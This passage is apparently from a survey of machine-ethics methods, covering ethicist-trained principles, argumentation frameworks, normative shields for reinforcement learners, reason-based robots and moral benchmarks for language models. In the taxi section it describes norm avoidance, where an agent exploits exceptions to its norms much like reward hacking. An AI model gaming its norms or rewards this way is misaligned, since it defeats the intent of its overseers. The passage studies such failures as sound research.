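Every method so far needs someone to supply the norms, weights or value order. One way to obtain them is to have ethicists judge examples and let a program find the pattern in their answers. Another is to correct an agent while it acts. Applying the norms is difficult when the agent learns its behaviour by trial and error, because it must connect a conclusion such as "rescue her" with movements that nobody programmed.

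### Learning a principle from ethicists' judgements

The value-driven agent is a robot assistant for elderly people that ranks its possible actions by an ethical principle learned from cases. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works and adds a layer of formal argument.

The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage her if she has been still for too long, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. It describes its situation with ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist provided, converts these perceptions into a score for each action on each of seven duties. A score of 2 means the action strongly satisfies the duty, and −2 means it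 strongly violates the duty.

In the paper's main example, the robot is fully charged and has reminded the patient to take her medication, but she has refused. The table compares warning her with charging.

| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Minimum under clause u7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
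| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The principle consists of ten clauses, each of which sets a minimum difference for every duty. Action a is ethically preferable to action b if some clause u satisfies

score(a, d) − score(b, d) ≥ u(d) for every duty d.

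Every difference in the table meets the minimum in u7, so warning is preferable to charging. None of the ten clauses ranks charging above warning. Eight rule this out because charging is two points worse on harm, and the other two require charging to be better at preventing persistent immobility, which it is not. Warning is also preferable to the other four actions, so the robot warns the patient.

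The clauses come from GenEth, a program that questions ethicists about pairs of actions. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A positive example is a pair in which the ethicists prefer the first action, and reversing the pair gives a negative example. GenEth starts with every minimum at its lowest possible value, so the principle accepts every pair. It then raises selected minimums until the principle rejects all negative examples and still accepts all positive ones.

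Suppose, in a made-up case with two duties, that the ethicists prefer an action that is two points better on harm and one point worse on autonomy, written (2, −1). Reversing the comparison gives (−2, 1), which the clause should reject. A clause with the minimums (−4, −4) accepts both pairs, but raising the minimum for harm to −1 excludes the reversed one. The resulting clause, (−1, −4), fits the ethicists' judgment, but it also implies that an action can be preferable when it is one point worse on harm and four points worse on autonomy. Another case would correct this, but only if someone asked the ethicists about it.

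The published principle has a similar gap. Four points is the largest possible difference on a duty, so a minimum of −4 sets no limit. Under u7, a one-point advantage on harm can therefore justify any loss of autonomy. This does little damage as long as the robot's most intrusive action is notifying an overseer. If a designer added the action "medicate a patient who refuses", the same clause could rank it above a warning. GenEth also learns only from cases on which the ethicists agree, and the patterns it finds may not hold for cases on which they disagree.

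### The argumentation layer

The argumentation layer represents the robot's choice using assumption-based argumentation, the system Baldi and colleagues applied to the medication case. For each action, the robot assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable, which gives an argument for doing it. Each comparison between two actions gives a rule. For example, if clause u7 holds and the consequences of warning are acceptable, then those of charging are not. The argument built from this rule attacks the argument for charging. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the framework has one extension, and it recommends warning.

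Liao and colleagues prove that an action can come first in the robot's ranking exactly when some extension contains the argument for it. The layer therefore does not change the choice, but it records which clause defeated each rejected action.

One of their simplifications undermines this result. They normally construct arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, because they consider other actions less preferable anyway. But an action that scored 0 on every duty would be preferable to charging under clause u5, which tolerates a one-point loss of readiness, and yet this action would have no argument in its favour, like the harmless footpath in the pharmacy example.

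The layer also lets the robot argue about the facts. Suppose its sensors report that the battery is low, that it is fully charged, and that it is behaving abnormally. The report of a full battery counts against the report of a low one only if the battery is behaving normally. The abnormality defeats that argument, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. Charging now scores 2 on readiness.

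The paper states that the rules for comparing actions remain the same after this change, but a new one follows from its own numbers. Charging is now three points better on readiness than looking for a task and two points worse on the patient's good, which meets clause u9. The reverse comparison still meets clause u4, so the two clauses conflict. If these were the robot's only options, it would have no ethical basis for charging a nearly empty battery. The conflict has no effect in the example because warning is preferred to both actions, and the robot could run for a long time before anyone noticed the problem.

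### Filtering a learned policy

The value-driven agent chooses from six actions that its designers understand. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns from them a policy that gives an action for every state. A policy that earns a high reward may still break norms, and it contains no explicit rule that a designer could correct.

In 2021 Emery Neufeld and colleagues addressed this problem with a normative supervisor, a program that checks a trained agent's actions against a set of norms. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player can eat ghosts for extra points after swallowing a power pellet. In the "vegan" version a norm forbids eating any ghost, and in the "vegetarian" version it forbids eating the blue one. The game is a useful test because the extra points give the agent a reason to break both norms. An earlier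 project had introduced vegan Pac-Man and used multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from several rewards at once.

The supervisor expresses the norms and the current state of the game in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions whose rules hold unless other rules override them. A theorem prover then determines which actions comply with the norms. The supervisor acts as a shield by blocking actions that would break a norm, and the agent takes the best of those that remain. It resolves conflicts between norms, as Dung's extensions do, but it applies prioritised rules directly instead of building a graph of arguments.

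*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with Answer Set Programming, the method that Shams and colleagues used for planning. Its experiments trained the agent on 250 games and tested the supervisor on 1,000. The norm proved difficult to apply in these experiments because Pac-Man can eat a ghost without moving towards it, if the ghost moves into him. The new version forbids him to stop where this could happen, although he might still eat one despite the rule.

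*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaced the ban with a more abstract duty. Pac-Man must always be benevolent, and eating a person is not benevolent. A program can't apply this duty until further rules connect it with events in the game, such as Pac-Man and a scared ghost meeting on the same square. The experiments used a miniature game with a single ghost because the learning method could not handle the full game.

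A shield acts only when a violation is imminent, by which time the agent may have no good options left. Neufeld's later design brings the norms into the training. As Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes it, the agent learns two estimates for each action a in each state s:

Q_R(s, a), the total reward it can expect, and
Q_V(s, a), the violations it can expect, counted as negative numbers.

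The agent keeps the actions whose Q_V is above a threshold, or the one with the highest Q_V if none is. It then takes the action with the highest Q_R among these. Since Q_V includes later violations, the agent can leave a route before every action is forbidden. The designer still has to write all the norms and choose the thresholds.

### Reasons as default rules

A supervisor whose norms are complete from the start cannot learn that it has overlooked a reason. John Horty, whose version of consequentialism Bench-Capon considered, developed an account of reasons that makes such learning possible. In his account, a reason is the premise of a default rule and supports the rule's conclusion unless something interferes. Dargasz (2025) bases a learning agent on this account in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

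A default theory has three parts:

⟨W, D, <⟩,

where W is a set of facts, D is a set of default rules of the form X → Y, and δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ has priority over rule δ. A scenario S is a set of rules that the agent accepts. Relative to S, a rule can have these properties:

- It is triggered if W and the conclusions of S imply its premise.
- It is conflicted if W and the conclusions of S imply that its own conclusion is false.
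- It is defeated if some triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, together with W, implies that its own conclusion is false.

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario S is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to S.

Dargasz's running example is a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. Someone is standing on the bridge (B), and someone else has fallen into the river and will drown without help (D). The robot has two rules:

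δ₁: B → do not push anyone off the bridge
δ₂: D → rescue the person in the water

Suppose the robot can't reach the drowning person without pushing the other one aside. W then contains B, D and the fact that the robot cannot satisfy both obligations. Without a priority there are two proper scenarios, {δ₁} and {δ₂}. The set {δ₁, δ₂} is not proper because its conclusions contradict W, and the empty set is not proper because both rules are binding relative to it. This is the same deadlock as between giving the medication and withholding it. If the robot ranks δ₂ above δ₁, δ₂ defeats δ₁ and the only proper scenario is {δ₂}.

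Horty considers two accounts of what an agent ought to do when several proper scenarios remain. On the conflict account, the agent has every obligation that follows from at least one of them, so the robot ought to rescue and also ought not to push. On the disjunctive account, it has only the obligations that follow from all of them, so it ought either to rescue or to refrain from pushing. Dargasz states these two definitions the other way round, but her agent follows the disjunctive account as described here. Horty also lets reasons determine the priorities, much as arguments about preferences do in Modgil's extended frameworks. Dargasz's agent uses the simpler version, in which the priorities do not depend on the circumstances.

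### An agent that learns reasons from feedback

Dargasz adds an ethics module to the usual reinforcement-learning design. At each step it works as follows:

1. The environment reports the morally relevant facts, such as B and D.
2. The module checks which obligations no single action would satisfy together, and adds these conflicts to W.
3. It calculates the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
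4. If the chosen scenario contains a moral goal, such as a rescue, a policy trained for that goal takes control. If it contains only constraints, such as not pushing anyone, a shield blocks the actions likely to violate them and the robot continues its delivery.

The robot starts with no moral rules. A moral judge watches it and, when it neglects an obligation, reports the obligation and the reason for it. If the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge reports "rescue" and "someone is in the water", and the robot adds δ₂ to its rules. It also ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it was acting on. A robot that held back to avoid a collision would therefore learn that δ₂ has priority over δ₁. People naturally give this kind of feedback, since they often say what someone did wrong and why.

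The method depends on the judge being consistent. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the design, notes that human feedback may be inconsistent and leaves the problem to future research. Inconsistent feedback could do severe damage under the update rule as Dargasz writes it. Suppose one judge teaches the robot to put rescuing first, and another later corrects it for pushing someone. The robot now ranks each rule above the other, so each defeats the other. The only proper scenario in the dilemma is then the empty one, and the robot resumes its delivery, bound by neither rule. More feedback cannot repair this, because the robot only adds priorities, and an empty scenario contains no rules for a correction to rank lower. A designer would at least need to check for cycles in the priorities before accepting a correction.

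The update can also change more priorities than the judgment supports. If the robot was acting on two rules and only one of them conflicted with the neglected obligation, it still ranks both below that obligation. If the other rule concerned a patient's privacy, the robot would then rank rescue above privacy, although the judge had expressed no view about privacy.

### The bridge experiments

Dargasz built a prototype and tested it in a simulated 7-by-7 grid, with land on two sides of a river and up to three bridges. Separate neural networks learned to deliver packages, to rescue people and to predict collisions. The moral judge was a program with fixed rules. Its feedback over 100 episodes (complete runs of the simulation) taught the robot to put rescuing first. She compared this robot with one that used a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which a single policy maximises a weighted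 sum of moral and practical rewards. The method calculates a weight large enough to guarantee that the best policy puts ethics first.

The table shows the results for 1,000 test episodes each. In the last two rows, every episode began in the dilemma and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the river.

| Test | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed | Deliveries |
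|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based robot, fixed drowning time | 631 | 631 | 44 | 1,000 |
| Weighted-reward robot, fixed drowning time | 874 | 874 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reason-based robot, 10% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 | 1,000 |
| Reason-based robot, 30% risk of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 | 1,000 |

When the drowning time was fixed, the reason-based robot pushed someone in exactly the 44 episodes where it detected a conflict, as the judge had taught it. The weighted-reward robot never pushed anyone, because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait.

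The weighted-reward robot scored better in the experiments. Dargasz replies that it relied on peculiarities of the simulation, such as the exact drowning time, which a robot on a real riverbank would not know. That is a fair worry, but the experiments do not show that her robot would do better in the real world. She could not compare the two in environments with random outcomes because the weighted-reward method doesn't apply to them.

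The last row of the table also counts against ignoring probabilities. When the person in the water was likely to drown before help arrived, the robot still pushed people off the bridge to attempt a rescue, and it pushed off more people than it rescued. Dargasz considers the fixed priority an advantage because a slight change in the odds cannot cause a sudden change in behaviour, but she accepts that a robot should in principle be able to take likely consequences into account. The robot learned this priority faithfully from its judge, but many people would reject the priority itself because they think pushing someone into danger is worse than failing to rescue someone else.

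The robot sometimes reasoned soundly and recognised the right obligation but did not act as its judge expected, because it had learned a different idea of what fulfilling that obligation involved. The judge thought that avoiding a push meant staying off an occupied bridge, but the network had learned only to avoid the collision itself. The judge expected the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network had learned to go to the nearest person.

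The separate networks make some changes easier. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the reason-based robot rescued someone in only 99 of 396 episodes, but retraining the rescue network alone restored its performance. After the same change, the weighted-reward robot rescued someone in 61 of 791 episodes and needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger 9-by-9 grid, the reason-based robot made 568 rescues in 577 episodes, while calculating the weight for the weighted-reward robot exceeded a two-hour limit.

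However, the parts are not fully independent. In one test, a person permanently blocked the left-hand bridge. The delivery network, trained without the shield, had learned to use that bridge. Once the shield was active, the robot repeatedly tried to enter the bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. After Dargasz retrained the network with the shield in place, the robot took the other bridge and delivered every package. Neufeld and colleagues had the same problem with their supervisor. A designer who adds a new constraint to a working robot should therefore expect to retrain its ordinary behaviour as well.

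Several important parts of the design remain proposals. Dargasz proposes using a human judge or a group of them, with ethicists involved and perhaps a starting set of widely accepted reasons, but no person gave feedback in her experiments. The shield is a rough prototype that assumes at most one action in any state could push someone. The module cannot weigh probabilities, and it always puts moral goals before the robot's task. In another test, the robot did not take a small detour to deliver its package on the way, even though the person in the water was in no danger of drowning.

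### Training an agent with argument graphs

Dargasz's judge reports one reason at a time. Alcaraz instead uses whole argument graphs to judge a learning agent. He had earlier helped to develop AJAR, a framework with one judge for each moral value. After every action, each judge selects the arguments that apply, calculates the grounded extension and counts the accepted arguments for and against what the agent did. Its score can be

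pros / (pros + cons),

or ½ if there are no such arguments. The framework then combines these scores with the reward for the agent's task.

If rewards and penalties for violations are combined into one score, the agent can learn to violate a norm when the extra reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose a taxi can earn a reward of 10 by stopping illegally in the road, or 8 by driving on to a parking space. If each violation subtracts 1 point, stopping illegally still scores 9, so the taxi learns to do it. Alcaraz's design, π-NoCCHIO, avoids this by adopting Neufeld's separate estimates for rewards and violations. With the violation threshold set to 0, the agent rejects the illegal stop before it compares rewards.

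Alcaraz adapts the Jiminy Advisor and, like it, takes norms from several stakeholders. Each norm is an argument in its own graph. In his example, a norm forbids stopping on the road, and the taxi company adds an exception that lets taxis stop briefly for customers. The company accepts that the exception lapses when the taxi is off duty, and the police add that it also lapses if there is a parking space nearby or the road is high-speed.

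When a working taxi stops on an ordinary street with no parking space, the exception defeats the norm and the agent receives no penalty. If there is a space nearby, that fact defeats the exception, the norm returns to the grounded extension and the agent receives −1. This judge evaluates only what has already happened, whereas the Jiminy selects actions beforehand. The stakeholders therefore don't have to predict the effects of each action, but the agent has to commit violations during training to learn from them, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so on a public road.

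An agent trained in this way can also learn to exploit the exceptions. The taxi might drive past an empty parking space to a street that has none, and stop in the traffic there. It would break no norm, so the graph would correctly record no violation. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend. The earthquake team could similarly escape a duty by never testing the water. Alcaraz doubts that drafting the norms more carefully would solve the problem, because conceptual flaws in software have often gone unnoticed.

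Writing the graphs by hand takes a lot of work, so he also proposes ARIA, an algorithm that extracts them from records of behaviour. The user supplies the norm, and ARIA looks for circumstances that create exceptions to it and circumstances that cancel those exceptions. Records of behaviour show what people do, which may differ from what they ought to do. If most taxis in the records stop illegally when it rains, an algorithm of this kind could learn that rain is an exception. Someone with authority over the norm would have to review the graph before an agent used it.

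### Language models as sources of arguments

People usually express their reasons in ordinary language, in clinical notes, complaints and regulations. A language model can turn such text into a graph of arguments and attacks, and a formal procedure can then determine which arguments to accept. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggested a related use, in which a model selects the arguments relevant to a case. Using language models in these ways could supply objections that a designer had missed, and anyone could still repeat the final calculation. However, small errors in the graph can reverse the result.

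In the medication case, suppose a nurse writes, "She refused because she thinks it contains something she is allergic to. It doesn't." The correct graph is the earlier one, in which the arguments for giving the medication (G) and for respecting her refusal (N) attack each other, and the argument that her refusal rests on a mistake (M) attacks N. The table shows what happens to the grounded extension when the extracted graph contains an error.

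| Extracted graph | Grounded extension | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | {M, G} | Give the medication |
| M attacks G instead of N | {M, N} | Withhold it |
| M is missing | Empty | Deadlock |
| M appears twice, in different words | Both versions of M, and G | Give the medication |

It is easy to attach M to the wrong target, because the note doesn't specify what the patient's error counts against. The grounded extension {M, N} doesn't reveal the mistake, since it is a correct answer to a different question. The repeated argument does no harm here because attacks in Dung's framework are not added together. In a method that adds the weights of reasons, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, listing the same reason twice would double its weight. A model that tended to restate one side's case at greater length would then bias the result toward that side.

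A designer can guard against some of these errors. The program could translate each attack back into a plain sentence, such as "her mistake about the drug is a reason to discount her refusal", and ask the nurse to confirm it. It could also extract the graph several times and refer the case to a person if the verdicts differ. Agreement between extractions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may misread a sentence the same way each time. The nurse can catch that error if she sees the attacks, but she is unlikely to notice it from the verdict alone.

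## Explaining decisions and evaluating the mechanism

A nurse who sees only a robot's verdict, "give the medication", can't tell whether the robot reasoned well or attached an argument to the wrong target. With an argument graph, the robot can show her which objections it considered and why they failed. But an accurate explanation can still describe a bad decision, so the decision mechanism also needs testing.

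### Reading an explanation off the graph

Take the medication case with three arguments: give the drug because it would improve the patient's health (G), withhold it because she has refused (N), and her refusal rests on a mistake about the drug (M). G and N attack each other, M attacks N, and the robot accepts M and G. It can build an explanation in four steps:

1. Name the argument for the chosen action.
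2. List every argument that attacks it.
3. For each attacker, name an accepted argument that defeats it.
4. Treat each newly named argument in the same way, and stop at arguments that nothing attacks.

The result is "Give the medication, because it would improve her health. She has refused it, but her refusal rests on a mistake about what it contains." The explanation stops there because nothing attacks M. A nurse who knows that the patient has made no mistake can see at once which part to dispute.

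This procedure always ends for arguments in the grounded extension, because the robot can defend each argument by citing ones that entered earlier. M enters in the first round and G in the second. The procedure may not end for arguments in a preferred extension. Without M, {G} is a preferred extension, but the only accepted argument that defeats N is G itself. The robot would then explain that it gives the medication because the argument for giving it defeats the argument against, which describes the calculation correctly but is useless to the nurse.

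A value order would supply the missing reason, which is that N's attack fails because the robot ranks beneficence above autonomy. A full explanation therefore has to include the accepted arguments, the attacks that failed, and the preferences that made them fail.

An agent that learned its principle from cases can also cite those cases to explain a decision. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that links each clause of a principle to the training cases the clause covers. A robot could name the clause that ranked one action above another and cite a similar case that ethicists had judged. A critic could reply that the two cases differ in some way that matters.

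### Explaining a plan through dialogue

Shams and colleagues present the explanation of a plan as a conversation. They use a game called Socratic discussion, which the argumentation researcher Martin Caminada and colleagues developed for preferred extensions. One player defends the plan and the other questions it, under these rules:

- The defender opens with the argument for the plan.
- The questioner replies with an argument that attacks anything the defender has put forward so far, and may not use the same argument twice.
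- The defender must answer with an argument that attacks the one the questioner has just used.
- The questioner wins if both players have used the same argument, because the defender has then relied on something that he also rejected. Otherwise, whoever makes the last move wins.

In the paper's example, an employee's agent defends a plan to go on strike and obtain a certificate. The questioner asks why the plan leaves out the employee's report, and the defender answers that it includes the strike, which conflicts with submitting the report. The questioner then asks why the plan violates a duty to attend a meeting. The defender answers that it complies with a duty to attend an interview, which conflicts with the meeting. The questioner has no further objection, so the defender wins.

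The defender can win this game for any plan that belongs to a preferred extension, so a win does not fully explain why the agent chose that plan. A third plan in the example submits the report and obtains the certificate, but violates two norms. Shams and colleagues rank it below the strike plan because of the extra violation, yet its defender would win as well. Winning shows that the agent has an excuse for each of the plan's failures. To explain why it chose the strike plan over the third plan, the agent would also have to say that both achieve two goals and the strike plan violates one norm fewer.

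In *Argumentation-based Normative Practical Reasoning*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues use a different game, based on the grounded extension. The proponent claims that the agent should accept a plan, and the opponent either asks why or concedes. The proponent can answer that an argument is acceptable because all its attackers are rejected, or that it is rejected because at least one attacker is accepted. The opponent is as sceptical as the rules allow and concedes an argument's status only after conceding the status of the attackers that determine it.

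In one example, an employee wants to gain a qualification and go on strike. If she pays for the test with company money, she has a duty to attend a meeting, which she cannot do while on strike. Her choice depends on how she ranks the strike against the duty.

| Higher priority | Best plan | Reason given in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Gain the qualification, strike and miss the meeting | The strike defeats the duty |
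| Duty to attend | Gain the qualification and attend the meeting | The duty defeats the strike |

Each dialogue takes eight moves and correctly shows which argument won, but neither includes the ranking that decided the outcome. An employee who asked why the agent had ignored the meeting would be told "because of the strike" and have to guess why the strike took priority. Shams and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add preferences to the dialogue. If the employee had no ranking, the grounded extension would contain no plan, and the proponent would have nothing to defend.

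### Faithful explanations and persuasive ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports the arguments, attacks and preferences that produced the decision, and persuasive if people accept it as a good reason. The value-driven robot could faithfully tell a patient that it warned her because clause u7 requires an advantage of at least one point on harm and warning her had an advantage of two, but she would probably learn little from this. A fluent paragraph about caring for her health might persuade her even if the robot had picked its action at random.

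Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without revealing which was which. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including virtuousness, intelligence and trustworthiness. These ratings measure the quality of the text, not whether the stated reasons had anything to do with how the model reached its verdict.

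In their paper on the value-driven robot, Liao and colleagues cite earlier experiments on different types of explanation, such as traces of a system's steps, accounts of its strategy and justifications of its conclusions. Justifications changed users' attitudes towards the system most. This is encouraging, but a good justification might also make people more willing to trust a system that was wrong.

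Shams and colleagues left testing their dialogues on people to future work, and proposed measuring how likely a person is to accept the system's recommendation. Acceptance alone would be a poor measure, because an explanation could score well by persuading people to accept a wrong decision. A better experiment would plant errors in some of the graphs, for example by making M attack G instead of N. One group would see only the verdict, another the dialogue, and a third a fluent paragraph. If the dialogue helps, the people who see it should reject more of the wrong decisions without rejecting more of the right ones.

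### Proved properties

Unlike a collection of examples, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Dung proved that every framework has exactly one grounded extension. Liao and colleagues add that a framework with no cycles of attack has the same single extension under the grounded, preferred and stable rules, so its designer does not have to choose between them. Most ethical dilemmas contain a cycle, because arguments for incompatible actions attack each other. A strict value order can remove the cycle by cancelling one of the two attacks.

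Consistency is the other property that researchers usually prove. Direct consistency means that no extension contains contradictory conclusions. Indirect consistency means that no contradiction appears even after the agent draws every conclusion that follows by strict rules. Suppose the robot accepts both "give the medication" and "respect her refusal". These do not contradict each other as written, but a contradiction follows once the robot applies a strict rule that giving the medication overrides the refusal.

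Shams and colleagues prove both properties for their plans. The indirect one follows from the direct one because their model has no strict rules. Baldi and colleagues deliberately give up some of this protection by letting the user tolerate inconsistency up to a budget. If the budget is large enough, an extension can support both giving and withholding the drug.

A proof also depends on the definitions behind it. A programmer who followed either of two published definitions exactly would build an agent that never recommended anything. The 2016 definition by Shams and colleagues literally counts a plan as best only if no plan is at least as good. Every plan is as good as itself, so none can qualify, though their example makes clear that they meant "better". Baldi and colleagues define the grounded extension as the smallest admissible set, which is always the empty set. Their program does not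 compute grounded extensions, so the error does not affect it.

Even with correct definitions, the theorems don't show whether the designer has described the world accurately. If she labelled a harmful drug as good for the patient's health, the robot's conclusions would still be unique and consistent, but the patient would be harmed.

### Computational cost

Computing the grounded extension takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so a framework with n arguments needs at most n + 1 rounds, and each round only requires checking the attacks.

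An agent's arguments can have far more preferred extensions than there are arguments. Suppose an agent faces k unrelated dilemmas, each consisting of two arguments that attack each other. It can resolve each dilemma either way, which gives 2ᵏ preferred extensions. Twenty dilemmas contain 40 arguments but produce 1,048,576 preferred extensions. By contrast, a program can establish in a single round that the grounded extension is empty.

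A cautious agent might use sceptical acceptance, which requires an argument to be in every preferred extension. To show that an argument fails this test, a program has to find a preferred extension that leaves it out. It must also confirm that no larger admissible set contains that extension, which can require a long search. The computer scientist Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that deciding sceptical acceptance is Π₂ᵖ-complete. This places it a level above NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. No known method solves either problem in polynomial time for every graph.

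These results describe the worst case, and an agent may never encounter a graph that hard to solve. Since 2015, developers have compared argumentation solvers in a recurring contest, the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation. The contest helps designers choose a solver, but it starts from finished graphs, so it doesn't measure the time an agent needs to build its arguments. In the planning work, the agent searches for plans before it builds arguments, and that search can take more time than the later steps. A useful timing test would cover the whole process and record what the agent does when time runs out.

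Choosing a different rule of acceptance to save time can also change the decision. The program by Baldi and colleagues, whose code is public, can compute either stable or naive extensions. Naive extensions are maximal conflict-free sets and need not defend their members. In the medication case with M, they are {M, G} and {N}. Under the second, the robot would respect the refusal even though M's objection to it is unanswered.

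### Worked dilemmas

Recent papers mostly support their methods with proofs and worked examples. Yu and colleagues prove when different rules of acceptance agree, and illustrate their framework with the Café or Kid case and a custody decision. Baldi and colleagues provide a working program and running examples. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues work through the case of the secret cigarette. These examples don't measure how often a method would be right about new cases.

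A worked dilemma can still show that a framework can represent a distinction people care about, as Café or Kid does for the difference between what a person may do and what he must do. It can also count against a rule by showing that it leads to a verdict few people could accept, as with the preference rule that sends the man to the café while the child burns.

A successful example is weak evidence that a mechanism works, because the designer normally knows the right answer before choosing the weights, and with enough adjustable weights a mechanism can reproduce almost any single verdict. A stricter test would fix the method first and then have someone else encode a set of unfamiliar dilemmas without knowing what answers people had given. Legal cases suit this test well because courts have already recorded the outcomes. For instance, one could build Bench-Capon and Modgil's account of car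 searches from two of their three cases and check whether it predicts the third.

### Agreement with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson compared their program's choices with those of ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. The test had 28 questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. Individually, the ethicists agreed with the program on 28, 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions. A majority of the five agreed with it on every question.

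The sample makes this result look better than it is. The ethicist who agreed on all 28 questions was the project's own, and without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. Also, 17 of the 28 questions came from the cases used to train the program, which it reproduces by design. Those questions test whether other ethicists share the judgements used in training, so only the remaining 11 show whether the learned principles extend to new cases. Five ethicists are also too few to represent their profession, let alone the patients and drivers the decisions would affect.

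The ethicists disagreed most about treatment, specifically whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who had refused it. This is very close to the dilemma in the medication case. Anderson and Anderson consider it a less likely use for an autonomous system, and hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. That limit is sensible for a robot acting alone, but it excludes many of the conflicts for which designers turn to argumentation. High agreement on the easier questions is little evidence about these harder conflicts.

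Anderson and Anderson also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. Clearer questions would remove some misunderstandings, but they would also lead the ethicists to describe each case as the program does, making it harder to notice a feature the program had missed.

An agreement test can miss a serious fault if it doesn't include a case that exposes it. GenEth learned a five-clause principle from six driving cases. An action is preferable under one clause if it is at least one point better at staying in lane, and under another if it is at least one point better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car must decide whether to take control and steer her back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, and leaving her alone is better for preventing harm, so the principle ranks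 each action above the other.

None of the eight driving questions covered this situation. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases cannot cover everything, and that more cases would refine it. A tester could look for such conflicts automatically by generating pairs of actions and checking whether each action is preferable to the other under the principle.

### Behaviour in simulation

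Simulation tests the whole agent, including its perception and movement. When Dargasz raised the risk of drowning in her bridge experiments, her robot followed its judge's priority but still pushed more people into the river than it rescued. A proof about its rules would not have revealed this, because the rules were working as intended.

A simulation can miss rare failures, however. Her weighted-reward robot pushed nobody in 1,000 episodes, but even if its true rate were one push in 0.3% of episodes, it would have about a 5% chance of pushing nobody in 1,000 independent episodes (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). More episodes would make such failures easier to find. A tester would have to change the simulated world to learn how far the robot depends on a fixed drowning time.

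### Testing language models as moral assistants

Researchers have begun testing language models' moral reasoning on a much larger scale. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) examined how well these models could serve as moral assistants, which help people think through a problem but leave the decision to them. They argue that people who hand over their moral decisions risk losing the ability to make them. A useful assistant therefore has to give good reasons as well as acceptable verdicts.

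The AMAeval benchmark divides moral reasoning into two steps. First, the model turns an abstract value into a precept for a particular situation. In one scenario, a terminally ill patient wants help to die, and the value of sanctity yields the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life. Then the model decides whether an action and its consequences satisfy the precept.

OpenAI's models generated the scenarios and both correct and incorrect reasoning about them. Annotators from a pool of eight, all with at least graduate-level education, then rated the reasoning. Their agreement was 0.68 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

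The benchmark tested 18 open models in two ways. Each model judged the prepared reasoning, with the human ratings as the standard, and wrote its own reasoning, which an automatic classifier graded. The table gives the highest accuracy any model achieved on each task.

| Task | Deriving a precept | Applying a precept |
|---|---|---|
| Judging prepared reasoning | 41.6% | 70.7% |
| Writing new reasoning | 80.4% | 98.1% |

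The highest overall score was 62.2 out of 100, for Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Galatolo and colleagues conclude that models are worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. The first row of the table is weak evidence for this because annotators had five possible labels for a derivation and two for an application, so a model that guessed evenly would score 20% on derivation and 50% on application. The second row is a fairer comparison because both tasks had two labels, and 17 of the 18 models did worse at deriving precepts.

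The classifier labeled only 75% of its test examples correctly, so small differences between models' scores mean little. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### Testing the values of agents

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how language-model agents act when values conflict. It contains 394 software environments, covering 16 domains, and 4,335 tasks. Each task puts two values in tension without stating the conflict. Psychologists checked the tasks and repaired or rewrote the faulty ones. Each task comes with two example sequences of actions, one favouring each value, and a scoring guide based on them.

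A language model uses the guide to give the agent's behaviour a score y of 0, 1 or 2 on each item. If w is the weight of an item, the agent's adherence to a value in that task is

R × Σwy / (2Σw),

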